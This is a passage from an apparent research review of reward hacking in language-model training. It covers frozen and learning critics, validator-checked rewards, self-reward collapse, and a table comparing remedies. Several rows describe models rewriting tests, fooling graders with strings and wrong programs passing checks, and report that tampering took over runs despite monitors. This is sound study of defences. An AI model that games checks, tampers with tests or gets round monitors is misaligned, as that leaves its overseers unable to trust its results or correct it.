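In the programming experiment, the critic wrote tests. At first, 42.3% of the frozen critic's tests exposed a real error. After three rounds of training the generator, only 33.9% did, while the rate for the critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. This is good evidence that a frozen critic's tests expose errors less often as the generator changes.

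The effect on the finished programs was much smaller. On HumanEval, the generator solved 93.3% of problems with the learning critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, up from 91.5% before training. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the difference between the two critics is two problems.

With biographies, training against the frozen critic left the smaller model with a slightly higher share of correct facts than training against the learning critic (82.5% versus 81.7%), but it reached that score by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, down from 19.6 before training, whereas with the learning critic they contained 21.6.

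The critic and generator could drift together if each were rewarded for agreeing with the other. Wu and colleagues limit this risk by rewarding the critic only for errors the validator confirms. When they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below the 61.9% before training.

Drift can still occur with a reliable validator, because the validator checks only the claims the critic flags. In the biography experiment, both models started as copies of the same model. If both learned the same wrong date of birth for someone, the critic may never flag it. An evaluation of every fact in the finished biographies found fewer errors than before, so this did not cause a general decline. But that evaluation used the same fact-checking method as the validator, so it would have missed the validator's mistakes.

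Systems without an outside check fail more easily. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers rewarded a model for matching its own majority answers, and its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. In another study, obtaining correct answers for 20% of problems prevented this kind of collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

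The critic changes throughout training, but a fixed validator determines whether it is right. These results therefore support continually searching for new failures more than changing the standard of correctness.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Error addressed | Where tested | Main cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed tasks (Helff and colleagues) | Answers that list cases instead of giving a rule | In training, on one benchmark | A suitable change for each type of task | Misses lists that use attributes instead of names |
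| Retrained graders (Li and colleagues) | Strings that fool a grader | In training, mainly with a 0.5-billion-parameter generator | A search and fine-tuning | False positives on up to 31% of questions with new strings |
| Search and patch (Rajan) | Wrong programs that pass | Offline | $3.60 for 11 tasks | Many generated tests reject correct code |
| Learning from failures (Xu and colleagues) | Rewards for wrong passes | In training, with two models | Weaker results with a single attempt | Learns little if the checker rarely rejects wrong work |
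| Penalty with a monitor | Rewritten tests | In training, three runs per setting | Checking every output, and lost learning from false alarms | Tampering took over one run with a 90% accurate monitor |
| Screening with a monitor | Rewritten tests | In training, three runs per setting | Checking every output, and fewer outputs to learn from | Tampering took over two of three runs with a weak monitor |
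| Inoculation prompting | Rewritten tests | In training, three runs per prompt | Lower performance with some prompts | Results vary widely between runs |
| Learning critic (Wu and colleagues) | Errors that a fixed critic stops finding | In training, on biographies and code | Training a second model and running a validator | Fails if the validator is unreliable |

The remedies in the table can't be ranked against each other, because each study used different tasks, models and errors. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. They found no remedy shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Combining remedies is an obvious next step, but a combination can fail in new ways. For example, a patched test that rejects correct code would break NOPO's assumption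 that failures are reliable.
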